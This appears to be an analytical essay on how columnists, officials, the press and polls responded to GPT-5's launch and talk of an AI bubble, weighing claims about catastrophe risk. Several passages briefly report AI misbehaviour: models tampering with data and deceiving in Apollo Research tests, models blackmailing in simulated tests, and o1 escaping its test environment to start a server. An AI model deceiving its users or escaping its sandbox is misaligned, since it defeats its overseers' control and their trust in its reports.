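If the bubble burst, AI companies would have less money for chips, which would probably slow them down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million, with the next generation expected to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Training compute had been growing fivefold a year. If the investments don't pay off, companies may cut spending sharply, and progress would then depend more on better algorithms.

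*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in compute could delay AI progress. In its model, spending on compute also pays for the experiments that produce better algorithms, so growth in METR's time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. OpenAI projects that its computing power will grow more slowly than in the past. Under that projection, AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. A crash would presumably cause a longer delay. Taken literally, the model implies that the time horizon would stop growing if compute stopped growing.

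But the model assumes that AI cannot improve itself through better software alone. That was a reasonable simplification in November 2025. A year later, METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so a shortage of new chips may now be less reliable at slowing progress. Both human and AI researchers still need chips for their experiments.

If the AI bubble burst, existing chips would also change hands. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* points out that a rich company convinced that AGI was coming could buy computing power for "cents on the dollar" and perhaps speed up its research. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta through its share structure, could keep spending when other companies' investors would not. The article still predicts that a crash would delay AGI overall if it scared off ordinary investors. Cheap chips might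 also make misuse easier, since running an existing model for a harmful purpose doesn't require a new training run.

Companies might also take less care if they were running out of money, because they would have reasons to release models early and to cut staff who bring in no revenue. There is little direct evidence, because no leading AI company has yet been through a crash. Plentiful money does not guarantee care either. During the boom, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported industry insiders' view that the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety. A crash might leave fewer competitors and so less pressure to hurry, or it might make the survivors desperate.

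Writers who worry about AI disagree about the politics. Anton Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, expects AI progress to survive a crash, since companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years' computing, but he fears for policy. Advocates of safety rules built their reputations by correctly predicting that AI would move faster than expected, and a crash would look like proof that they were wrong, whatever the models could do. He advises them to keep quiet for a while and not to explain that they had never ruled out a bubble.

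*We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a post on LessWrong, gives nearly the opposite advice. It predicts that a crash would leave AI companies short of money and political allies and turn journalists and the public against them, and it urges campaigners to be ready to win enforceable restrictions. Both forecasts could come true, because people can be angry at AI companies without believing in AI catastrophe. After the crash of 1929, the United States introduced new rules for banks and share dealing. Voters who lost their savings in a 2028 crash might well demand stricter accounting and limits on lending to data centres, but take no interest in whether anyone had tested the models for biological dangers.

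The timing of a crash could matter more than its size. A crash while models still needed much more compute to become dangerous might delay the danger by several years. If a company had already trained a dangerous model, it would still have the model after the crash and would badly need to sell it.

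## How columnists worried about catastrophe responded

Several opinion writers had treated an AI catastrophe as a serious possibility before August 2025. None of those compared here wrote that GPT-5 had changed their mind about the danger, though they disagreed about whether progress had slowed and which danger deserved attention first. Their silence is limited evidence that their opinions held steady, because a columnist who loses interest in a subject usually writes about something else.

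### Writers who denied the slowdown

Stephen Witt, who wrote a history of Nvidia, gave the most direct reply. His guest essay *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* (Witt, 2025) appeared in *The New York Times* on 10 October, five weeks after Marcus's. Since ChatGPT came out, Witt had been asking experts how much to fear from AI. He acknowledged that some people thought AI had reached a plateau with GPT-5 but answered that expert analysis suggested otherwise, and he did not mention a bubble.

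Most of his evidence came from METR's tests of GPT-5:

| Task | Time for a skilled person | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|---|
| Looking something up on Wikipedia | 1 minute | Nearly always succeeds |
| Setting up a simple web server | 15 minutes | Usually succeeds |
| Working out a mathematical function in the fewest steps | 20 minutes | Fails, like every other model |
| Exploiting a flaw in a web application | Under an hour | Succeeds about half the time |
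| Training a program to identify primates from their calls | About 6 hours | Succeeds, in about an hour |

OpenAI's earlier model o3 had never managed the primate task. Sydney Von Arx, a METR researcher, told Witt that this was perhaps the starkest difference between the two models. METR picked the example because it was striking, so it is weak evidence about the average task. But it helps explain why reviewers missed the advance, since hardly anyone testing a new chatbot asks it to build another AI.

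Witt also reported METR's projections that, if the trend held, the best models would sometimes complete eight-hour tasks by autumn 2026 and would complete week-long tasks half the time by late 2027 or early 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly a working week in September 2026, though on a new set of tasks. The week-long projection in one of the most alarmed essays of the autumn was therefore more than a year too slow.

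Witt was less convincing about the danger. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In one of his tests, a model advised a fictional chief executive who had to balance profits against climate targets, and it tampered with the data between 1% and 5% of the time. In an evaluation where Hobbhahn told GPT-5 that a single goal was its only measure of success, its rate of deception rose above 20%. Witt then imagined somebody telling a much more capable model that its only goal was to avoid being turned off, and supposed that it too would lie about 20% of the time. The evaluation doesn't show that the rate would carry over.

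Witt concluded that AI had reached the point nuclear fission reached in 1939, when a bomb became a concrete possibility. Physicists in 1939 could calculate how much energy a splitting atom released, but nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. Witt wrote that AI could wipe people out given a pathogen laboratory, bad safety guidelines and "enough intelligence", but the sceptics doubted that models would ever have enough intelligence. He also mentioned that Stanford scientists had used AI to design a virus, but they meant it to attack *E. coli* bacteria, which is very different from starting a human pandemic.

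Witt quoted an expert who disagreed with him, Leonard Tang, whose job is finding ways around AI safety filters. Tang worried more that AI was "too dumb to understand what it's doing". The essay also drew attention outside the *Times*. In Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence*, a commentator introduced it as "pretty frightening".

In August 2024, Kelsey Piper thought it plausible that the next big models would disappoint, and argued that safety would matter even if they did. By 10 December 2025, when The Argument published *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (Piper, 2025), she thought AI wasn't "even slowing down".

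Piper began with a chart from the *Financial Times*, based on work by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, that showed three possible futures for American income per person. In one, it grows about tenfold by 2034, which would require growth of roughly 29% a year. In another, it drops to zero because everybody is dead. In the third, it follows its usual trend. Piper called the chart "almost comically unhelpful", but more honest than most analysis of AI.

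She objected to people who forecast from their feelings. Those who hate AI tend to assume that it must be incompetent or useless, and those who like technology that it will make everyone richer without much disruption. Looking back over predictions for 2025, she was struck by how badly such forecasts had done. She noted that the claim that AI is "just a word guessing program" had spread from bitter academics to artists angry about plagiarism, and then to internet users sick of machine-written junk. If people with such different grievances all use the same technical argument, their grievances are probably part of the reason they use it.

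This describes Calcalist's article and many online comments well. It is less fair to Newport and Marcus, whose arguments about scaling and post-training need answers regardless of how the two feel about AI. The suspicion also applies in reverse, since people who fear AI have a motive to believe it is powerful. Piper's 2024 newsletter partly protects her from that charge. She returned to the subject in April 2026 with revenue figures, which are harder to dispute than a mood.

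### Writers who accepted it and stayed worried

*The Atlantic* published Matteo Wong's article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) two weeks after GPT-5 came out. Its subtitle called the industry's apocalyptic voices "more panicked—and harder to dismiss". Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told Wong it was too late to build adequate technical safeguards. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, thought the world was two years away from something it could lose control of.

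Wong placed the fall in public alarm well before GPT-5. Fear of extinction became respectable soon after ChatGPT's release and peaked in 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. By 2024 the shock had worn off, and chatbots were making errors such as telling people to put glue on pizza. Executives had begun to say that Chinese AI was a bigger threat than rogue AI, which is an argument for developing AI faster. Wong thought the people worried about catastrophe might be about to regain attention in 2025, partly because long reports full of data, such as "AI 2027", were harder to dismiss than open letters, and because models had deceived and blackmailed people in simulated tests.

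He conceded more to the sceptics than Witt or Piper did. GPT-5 seemed able to do new mathematics and answer hard medical questions, he wrote, but it couldn't reliably count letters, draw an accurate map or do basic arithmetic. He thought the previous year's breakthrough in reasoning and agents might already be reaching its limits. He also reported that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", had pushed back their forecast date for superintelligence.

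Wong stayed worried, but for different reasons. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Mozilla, told him that AI in a hospital or school was more dangerous because of its shortcomings. Wong described an elderly man whom a Meta chatbot had persuaded to visit "her" in New York. The man fell on the way and died three days later. Wong said the best reason to listen to the worriers was that a handful of people were shaping a very important technology with almost no oversight, not that superintelligence had become more likely.

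That argument is strong because it holds however much AI progress slows. But it supports regulating AI in general and gives no reason to expect extinction. A reader who feared superintelligence could have finished the article less afraid of it and more annoyed with Meta. About ten weeks later, Wong co-wrote *The Atlantic*'s account of how an AI crash might spread, so he took a slowdown, a bubble and the danger seriously at the same time.

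The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz also came to expect AGI later than before. In The Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, he said this was because there had been no "very large jumps in capability". (RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.) He still discussed which safety work most needed money. He had also argued, against Marcus, that progress remained rapid, which is consistent with his longer timeline because rapid progress can still be slower than feared.

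### Klein's turn to nearer harms

Ezra Klein changed his emphasis more than most. In *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI*, a July 2023 interview, he wanted the government to spend heavily on AI research, much of it on safety and on understanding how models work. He thought this would be expensive for a company but that a country could afford it. In a March 2025 column, he wrote that AGI was coming and that the government knew it.

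In his August column, which the Oman Observer reprinted in shortened form, Klein agreed with the critics that GPT-5 had moved AI forward a little but not far beyond its earlier limits. He thought much of the shock had already come with o3, released four months earlier. Using GPT-5 still filled him with "wonder and nerves".

Within three weeks of the launch, Klein was writing mainly about dependence on AI. He was most struck by how it was spreading. Surveys found that two in three doctors consulted it and about eight in ten programmers used it, and lawyers more often used it on their own than through their firms' official tools. These people had gone around their institutions, which partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected slow-moving institutions to hold AI back. Klein ended with the film *Her*, in which AI companions grow bored of people and leave, and asked what would happen if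 people came to love and depend on AIs that stayed.

In October Ezra Klein interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky on The Ezra Klein Show. According to the programme notes, talk of an AI apocalypse had become "a little passé" over the previous couple of years, and many of the people Yudkowsky influenced now worked for AI companies. This dates the change of mood to well before August 2025, as Wong's history does.

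Newport, in *The Case Against Superintelligence*, an episode of his podcast, played long clips of the interview before attacking it. Yudkowsky started with the difficulty of controlling existing models. In one security test, OpenAI's o1 had to break into a server and read a file, but the testers had forgotten to switch the server on. The model found another opening they had left by mistake, got out of the area it was meant to work in, and started the server. Yudkowsky argued that more powerful systems would be just as hard to control and would pursue goals that had nothing to do with people. He compared people to the ants that die when a skyscraper is built, even though the builders don't hate them.

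Klein pressed Yudkowsky on his certainty, pointing out that the title of Yudkowsky's book was not "If anyone builds it, there is a one to 4% chance everybody dies". Yudkowsky replied that catastrophe was a "straight line extrapolation" from a system getting what it most wanted, which would not be humans living happily ever after. Klein had found the weak point in Yudkowsky's argument, because examples of models misbehaving show that control is imperfect but fit a 4% or 40% chance of disaster about as well as a 99% chance. The o1 incident still deserved attention. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a much larger scale in the 2026 attacks on Hugging Face.

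Yudkowsky also said in the interview that companies weren't spending $500 billion on data centres to sell $20 subscriptions, according to HOLO's *Early AI Doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Still Sounding the Alarm* (2025). He thought they hoped to sell employers subscriptions at $2,000 a month. Bringing in $500 billion in a year would take about 2 billion subscribers at $20 a month, but only about 21 million at $2,000. This supports his account of the companies' hopes, but it doesn't show whether AI could do enough of an employee's work to be worth $2,000 a month.

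Klein explained his position most fully on another podcast, The Last Invention, that December. StationLM's *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025) has the transcript, in which he mentions neither GPT-5 nor a bubble. He said he took the risk of extinction seriously but thought working on nearer problems was the best way to deal with it. He rejected the idea that AI was "vaporware" or that it would stop advancing.

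Klein also thought the fear had faded because people had grown used to AI. They were using it to cheat on homework or, in his own case, to tidy a desk, and the more familiar it became, the less they believed it could kill everyone. Yet people who warn of catastrophe had predicted that AI would work its way into everything, so they had forecast the familiarity that made their warnings sound silly. If Klein is right, the fear would have faded even if GPT-5 had been superb.

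Klein doubted that an AI would improve itself into a superintelligence overnight, because the world had too much friction. He found it much easier to imagine people handing over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, until nobody understood the systems that ran their society. He wanted governments to start with limits on companion chatbots for children, independent testing of new models, and help for people who lost their jobs. He compared this to lifting light weights before attempting a record. He also argued that the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted AI free of regulation, would slow it down, because accidents such as Chernobyl and Fukushima had turned countries against nuclear power.

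The gym analogy holds only if governments have time to train and if easier tasks build the skills that harder ones need. A government that learns to check the age of chatbot users hasn't learned much about inspecting a laboratory. His proposal for independent tests is closer to what would be needed, but he admitted to StationLM's listeners that officials probably wouldn't act on an alarming result, because beating China came first. He also said he didn't believe in a sudden takeoff "at the moment". By late 2026, METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up made that view look less secure.

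### Friedman and Yglesias

Some worried writers used arguments that GPT-5's weak launch could do little to confirm or refute. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, Friedman wrote that AI would force the two countries to compete fiercely and to cooperate more deeply than they ever had. He relied on Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. According to a summary in the newsletter Chaotic Confluence, both men thought AI would get into every part of life and might become a new, autonomous species. In The New York Times' *Tom Friedman’s A.I. Nightmare and What the U.S. Can Do*, Friedman warned that without trust between the two countries, AI could become a "nuclear bazooka".

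Mundie's argument was more concrete by 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted access to their newest models because the models were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*, Mundie urged the two governments to work together "if only on this narrow issue". This case was stronger than his earlier one about a new species because he could point to existing products and was asking for much less.

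flyingpenguin's *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie* objected that Friedman sought no second opinion and couldn't judge his adviser's technical claims. The blog listed products that Mundie had been wrong about, including WebTV and Windows CE. Depending on one adviser is a real fault in a columnist with so many readers. Mundie's record with consumer gadgets matters less, and the attacks on Hugging Face and Australian government agencies have since supported his worry about hacking.

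Matthew Yglesias described the dispute a year before GPT-5, in *What the AI debate is really about* (2024). He complained that people divided the debate into "doomers" and optimists. He wrote that hardly anyone who worried about safety thought humanity was doomed, just as nobody calls people who want to regulate power stations "electricity doomers". He also argued that most of the supposed optimists didn't believe in superintelligence, but saw AI as the latest Silicon Valley fashion and happened to like Silicon Valley. He called them "normalizers", eight months before Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology". GPT-5 gave the normalizers a new argument but didn't change what the two sides disagreed about, and Yglesias still framed the dispute in much the same way in 2026.

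| Writer | Before GPT-5 | In the months after it | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper | Models may disappoint, but safety still matters | AI is not slowing down | Revenue has proved the critics wrong |
| Mowshowitz | Expected AGI sooner | Progress is rapid, but AGI is further off | AI research is speeding up, perhaps towards self-improvement in 2027 |
| Klein | Spend public money on safety research | Start with children, testing and jobs | – |
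| Yglesias | The real dispute is about superintelligence | – | The same dispute, and a crash would be survivable |

### How reviewers treated Yudkowsky and Soares's book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, when columns about a stall in AI progress were at their height. A few days earlier, Kevin Roose had profiled Yudkowsky in The New York Times (2025) as AI's "prophet of doom". The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted the profile as *DoomsdAI*. Roose wrote that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him.

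The book's argument depends on an AI far beyond GPT-5. The Spectator summarised the book's comparison of a transistor, which can switch a billion times a second, with a human synapse, which can fire about 100 times. On that basis, a machine could do a thousand years of thinking in a month, about 12,000 times as much as a person. In METR's primate task, GPT-5 was about six times as fast as a human engineer. Fast switches clearly don't translate directly into fast work, though a company can run many copies of a model at once.

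The critics mostly attacked the book's tone and certainty, and their objections would apply equally if GPT-5 had succeeded. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* reported that Stephen Marche, reviewing the book for *The New York Times*, compared it to the company of very annoying students. Semafor itself objected that the book left no room for compromise, since it called for even companies founded for safety to shut down. The New Statesman (2025) mocked Yudkowsky's 661,619-word Harry Potter novel. It also remarked that OpenAI was propping up the American economy, which has no bearing on whether Yudkowsky is right. Even Witt, who shared the authors' alarm, complained of "sensationalist fables".

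A kinder review, which the blogger Currier quoted, cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5%, or 9% among those who had thought about the question a lot. The reviewer said Yudkowsky's figure of more than 99% might reflect "hysterical monomania" or unusually deep thought, and felt that people had a duty to read him either way. The survey is weaker support for deep thought as the explanation than it looks, because people who already fear AI are more likely to spend time thinking about the danger, and 9% is still much closer to 5% than to 99%.

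Of the critics discussed here, Newport came closest to using the slowdown as an argument against Yudkowsky. On his podcast, he disputed that superintelligence was inevitable unless somebody stopped it, and he made the same point with his Tyrannosaurus analogy.

Lawfare noted that Yudkowsky's pessimism had stayed the same since 2022, although AI had changed a great deal. In 2022 he already thought it obvious that humanity wouldn't solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's goals match what people want. His fear was already so near its maximum that GPT-4's success didn't increase it, and GPT-5's reception didn't lower it. His position is consistent, but it invites the question of what would change his mind. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raised this issue in the title of their paper, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate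 work, so they have a stake in the answer. One reader replied that Yudkowsky had years earlier anticipated critics who would accept only empirical evidence. Nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, but people who warn about one should still say which results from today's models would count against their warning.

### DeBoer's reply to Mounk

The sharpest attack on alarmed writers came in a quarrel between two essayists, Yascha Mounk and Freddie deBoer, neither of whom mentioned GPT-5. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk wrote that AI was, at a "conservative estimate", comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and that it might end scarcity or make the human race obsolete. He divided deniers into those who call AI incompetent, those who call it a "stochastic parrot" that only predicts likely words, and those who expect it to have little economic effect.

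Mounk answered the parrot argument by saying that it doesn't matter how a machine does a job if it does the job well. To those who foresaw another dot-com crash, he pointed out that the Nasdaq share index now stood four times higher than before that crash. He called the crash a temporary downturn, although anyone who bought at the peak waited about 15 years to break even. He also argued that large gains arrive late because organisations, such as hospitals, have to change first. Narayanan and Kapoor make a very similar argument about electricity, but they conclude that AI is a normal technology, while Mounk concludes that people are underrating it.

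deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, answered that Mounk had mostly asserted that a forecast would come true. People have always believed that they live at the turning point of history, deBoer wrote, and he listed Christians, Jacobins and a Xhosa prophetess whose followers killed their cattle and starved. He recalled that brilliant people once expected the Human Genome Project to transform medicine within a few years. He asked believers in AI to stop telling him about the future and show him a change as visible as electric light.

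Some of deBoer's corrections were right. Mounk had called chatbots astonishingly good at chess, but deBoer noted that ChatGPT had just lost to a games console from 1978, and Witt also wrote that language models often attempt illegal moves. Other claims deBoer made were wrong. He wrote that Klein had hosted only AI maximalists on his show, but Klein had interviewed Gary Marcus in January 2023. He also said that models made up more facts as they grew more powerful, but OpenAI reported far fewer factual errors from GPT-5 than from o3.

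His best argument is the appeal to history, which should make anyone suspicious of a confident date for the end of the world. It is weaker against a modest probability, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe already thinks it probably won't happen. His demand for visible change was also premature by his own standard. He allowed the car 25 years to remake America, and ChatGPT won't be that old until 2047.

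DeBoer thought Mounk, Klein, Roose and Ross Douthat were all longing to escape from ordinary life. Douthat had opened his May 2025 conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat 2025), by asking when Skynet would be operational, though the question was as much a joke as an expression of longing. DeBoer's description fits Klein badly, since Klein wanted age checks on chatbots. Piper thought dislike of AI led people to underrate it, whereas deBoer thought unhappiness with life led people to overrate it, and both are probably right about some people.

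The word "denialist" also drew criticism. In January 2026, Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* attacked the AI executive Louis Rosenberg for using it, arguing that the label lets a writer declare victory without engaging with anyone's views. Mounk did engage with opposing views. But the word normally describes people who reject established facts, and nobody yet knew what AI would do to the economy, let alone to humanity.

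Unlike most people in this dispute, deBoer described in some detail how AI might disappoint. He claimed only that his scenario was plausible. Several AI companies go public and flop, coding assistants never get beyond editing, and people still have to check everything a model writes. Anthropic's record share sale and agents that can finish a week's programming count against the first two parts. The third has held up better. Late in 2026, OpenAI's agents still needed help with more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

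## Whether concern about catastrophe fell

The evidence about the press is mostly anecdotal, and columnists are a poor sample of everyone else because they publish their opinions for a living and look foolish if they drop them quickly. Officials in Washington sounded calmer about AI in August 2025, but most of the accompanying policy was older than GPT-5. American polls show no lasting fall in fear of AI, and by September 2026 that fear had risen sharply among liberals.

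### What Sacks and Krishnan wrote

David Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" on 9 August, two days after the launch, as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. The full post, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *David Sacks is correct* (2025), is more careful. Sacks argued that people who feared catastrophe had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models scored about the same, kept overtaking one another and had begun to specialise. He called this a "Goldilocks" situation, with five American companies competing and none in control, but acknowledged that it "could change".

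Sacks's observations were broadly accurate, and they are decent evidence that no take-off had started by August 2025. But in "AI 2027", the best-known take-off scenario, AI doesn't start automating AI research until early 2026, so the lack of a take-off six months earlier was weak evidence against it. Having several similar models also does nothing to prevent misuse, since someone planning an attack needs only one of them. Sacks was worried instead that corporations and the state would combine their power to censor people, and he thought competition made this less likely.

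Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, went further, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". GPT-5 was reasonable evidence that AGI was not imminent if "imminent" means within six months or a year, because it showed roughly what the leading company had ready to sell. It was poor evidence about the next five or ten years. One reply pointed out that Krishnan's proof depended on which of its models OpenAI had chosen to call GPT-5. If OpenAI had given the name to a different model, he would not have had this proof, even though the technology would have been the same.

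### The H20 chips

In the week after the launch, Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) wrote in the *Financial Times* article *Is AI hitting a wall?* that suspicions of a slowdown were "already starting to feed into US trade and tech policy". They cited Sacks's post and a deal between Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to restart sales of the H20 chip to China. According to unnamed analysts, Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had switched to making sure that American chips and models dominated worldwide.

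Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with American export rules. Obsolete noted that it is much weaker than Nvidia's best chips at training models but very good at running them, and that running models takes up a growing share of the industry's computing. The US government had blocked its sale in April 2025. Officials who believed AGI was close would see a serious risk in selling China large numbers of these chips, while those who thought AI was an ordinary product would see a ban as losing revenue and driving a customer to Huawei. It therefore makes sense that officials' views on AGI and on selling the chip would be linked.

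The dates don't support GPT-5 as the cause, however.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revokes Joe Biden's order on AI safety testing |
| February | Vice President JD Vance attacks "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris |
| June | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| 14 July | Nvidia says the government has promised licences for the H20 |
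| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 8 August | The Commerce Department starts issuing the licences |
| 9 August | Sacks publishes his post |
| 12 August | *The New Yorker* publishes Newport's column |

The US government decided to allow AI chip sales to China before anybody knew that GPT-5 was a disappointment. More than three weeks before the launch, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg's *Nvidia, AMD to Resume AI Chip Sales to China in US Reversal* (2025) called the decision a "dramatic reversal". The date on which licences began to go out comes from Digital Pakistan, a minor outlet, but the order of events hardly depends on it.

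GPT-5 may still have affected what came next. Trump said in August that he would consider letting Nvidia sell China a modified version of its more powerful Blackwell chips, and an official who thought AGI was far off would have found such sales easier to accept. But the *Financial Times* offered little evidence that GPT-5 had this influence. The one analyst it named on this point, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, was discussing a broader effort to get other countries to adopt American AI. He was guessing at motives when he said the change was "likely" due to a different belief about the chance of a sudden take-off.

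### An excuse for a policy already chosen

In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Mowshowitz argued most firmly from the order of events. He recalled that the administration had struck a deal with the United Arab Emirates, and that Sacks had described the "AI race" as a contest for market share, long before the disappointment over GPT-5. He called the botched launch "the latest talking point". He seems right about Sacks and the president. Newport, Schmidt and Marcus cannot have persuaded Sacks either, since he posted before their *New Yorker* and *Times* pieces came out.

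The launch probably had more effect on people in Washington who had no settled view. Dave Kasten, who works on AI safety policy there, was surprised by how widely the idea that GPT-5 was a failure had spread within about a week. Many of the people who asked him about it barely used AI. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, also said he got a lot of questions from policymakers about GPT-5 being a flop. Both accounts are anecdotes from people with similar jobs and worries, and neither person says that anyone changed a vote or a rule as a result.

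Sacks himself still acted as though the fear persisted. In November 2025 he blamed the public's distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", supposedly a $1 billion plot by billionaires in the effective altruism movement, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported him warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race.

The administration changed direction that spring because of a different model. Anthropic had given about 50 companies access to Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House objected to the company's plan to extend access to 120. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* described this as a sort of regulation. Officials also discussed a formal government review of new models before release, similar to the Biden policy that Trump had revoked on his first day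 back in office. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, published that May, said dismissal had turned into "something that resembles a mild panic". Its writer disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. By then Sacks had left his job as AI czar for a seat on an advisory council.

The panic was about hacking, and officials can fear hackers without believing that AI might cause human extinction. The White House also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government customers, which Anthropic denied. Still, one model with a demonstrated dangerous skill changed policy within weeks, while no policy change can be clearly traced to GPT-5's poor reviews.

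### The press

By late August 2025, several writers thought the press had changed its mind about AI. Fortune (2025) wrote that "the AGI fever is breaking" and described a wholesale shift towards pragmatism. Obsolete complained of a growing media consensus that progress had hit a wall. Both relied on examples, but when hundreds of articles about AI appear in a month, a writer can find examples of nearly any mood.

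The best-documented case is the *Financial Times* analysis's quotation from Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI until he resigned in October 2024 and said the world wasn't ready for it. The first published version quoted him as saying it made sense for people to focus on applications of AI instead of "more abstract ideas like AGI". Readers would have taken him to be relaxed about AGI. But he had gone on to say that the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly" and that today's systems were very limited compared with what was coming. Brundage posted the missing sentence on X, and the newspaper added it to the article without noting the change.

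Obsolete called the cut "egregious" and suspected that the newspaper had picked its story first and fitted the evidence to it. Mowshowitz gave the paper some credit for fixing it but thought most readers would have seen the shortened version. Brundage said his first sentence had been diplomatic throat-clearing, so he had accidentally supplied a quotation that worked on its own. The cut was misleading, whatever the reason for it. Obsolete's larger accusation is harder to support, because the article also quoted Sam Altman saying that models were improving rapidly and reported that investors seemed untroubled.

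Stuart Russell's part in the same article is perhaps more typical. The reporters introduced him as one of the earliest researchers to warn about uncontrollable AI, then wrote "But now" before his comparison of the boom to the one that collapsed in the 1980s. All his quoted remarks were about investors. A reader could easily conclude that Russell had moved from fearing AI to doubting it, though he told Garrison Lovely that year that the case for safety didn't depend on AGI being close. The reporters quoted him accurately, but he thought there might be both a crash and a catastrophe, and they needed only his views on the crash for their article.

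A count of articles would be better evidence than any of this. Researchers could collect every article about AI that a fixed list of newspapers and magazines published from January 2025 to December 2026, and record each week what share mentioned an AI bubble and what share mentioned extinction, existential risk or loss of control. Word counts alone would mislead, because an article that mocks fear of extinction also contains the word, so people who didn't know the articles' dates would need to rate whether each one treated the danger as serious, doubtful or silly.

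The researchers would need to report the number of articles as well as the share. Suppose these outlets publish 2,000 articles about AI a month and 80 of them, or 4%, present extinction as a serious risk. If excitement about a bubble brings the total to 3,000 and the 80 don't change, the share falls to 2.7%, though readers see as many warnings as before. These numbers are invented, but something like this could easily have happened in the autumn of 2025.

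They would also need several months of articles on each side of the launch. With one month and 2,000 articles on each side, a real fall from 4% to 3% would be only 1.7 times the standard error, too small to distinguish confidently from chance. With three months on each side, it would be about three times the standard error. But the three months after August 2025 would include Yudkowsky and Soares's book in September and a widely reported petition in October, both of which brought extinction back into the news.

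### The statement on superintelligence

The petition came from the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the pause letter of 2023. On 22 October 2025 it published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell signed it. So did Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan.

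Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, also signed, which suggests that Sacks did not speak for all of Trump's supporters. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but they did not sign this one, which called for a ban on something they were trying to build.

After ten weeks of columns about a stall in AI progress, people were evidently still not embarrassed to sign such a statement. But a list of signatures can't show how many people had stopped caring, because those people don't sign.

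### The same question, before and after

Our World in Data's *Data update* warns that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI is rare. The most useful question here comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks people how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov asked a very large sample in April 2023 and repeated the question that November (YouGov 2023). MarketingProfs reported the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two more from the months before GPT-5's release.

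| Date of survey | Adults asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Fear of extinction therefore fell after 2023, while AI was improving quickly, and was rising again before GPT-5 came out. That rise, six points from March to June, is barely larger than the margin of error. Each of the smaller polls has a margin of about four points, so the difference between two of them has a margin of nearly six.

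YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, compares answers to the same question in 2023 and 2026. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. About a quarter of American adults call themselves liberal, so if nobody else's opinion had changed, the national figure would have risen by about five points.

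A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out that people may say they are "very concerned" because extinction would be terrible, even if they don't think it at all likely. This is a good reason to distrust the level of concern in any single result, but it matters less for changes over time, unless people have begun to read the question differently.

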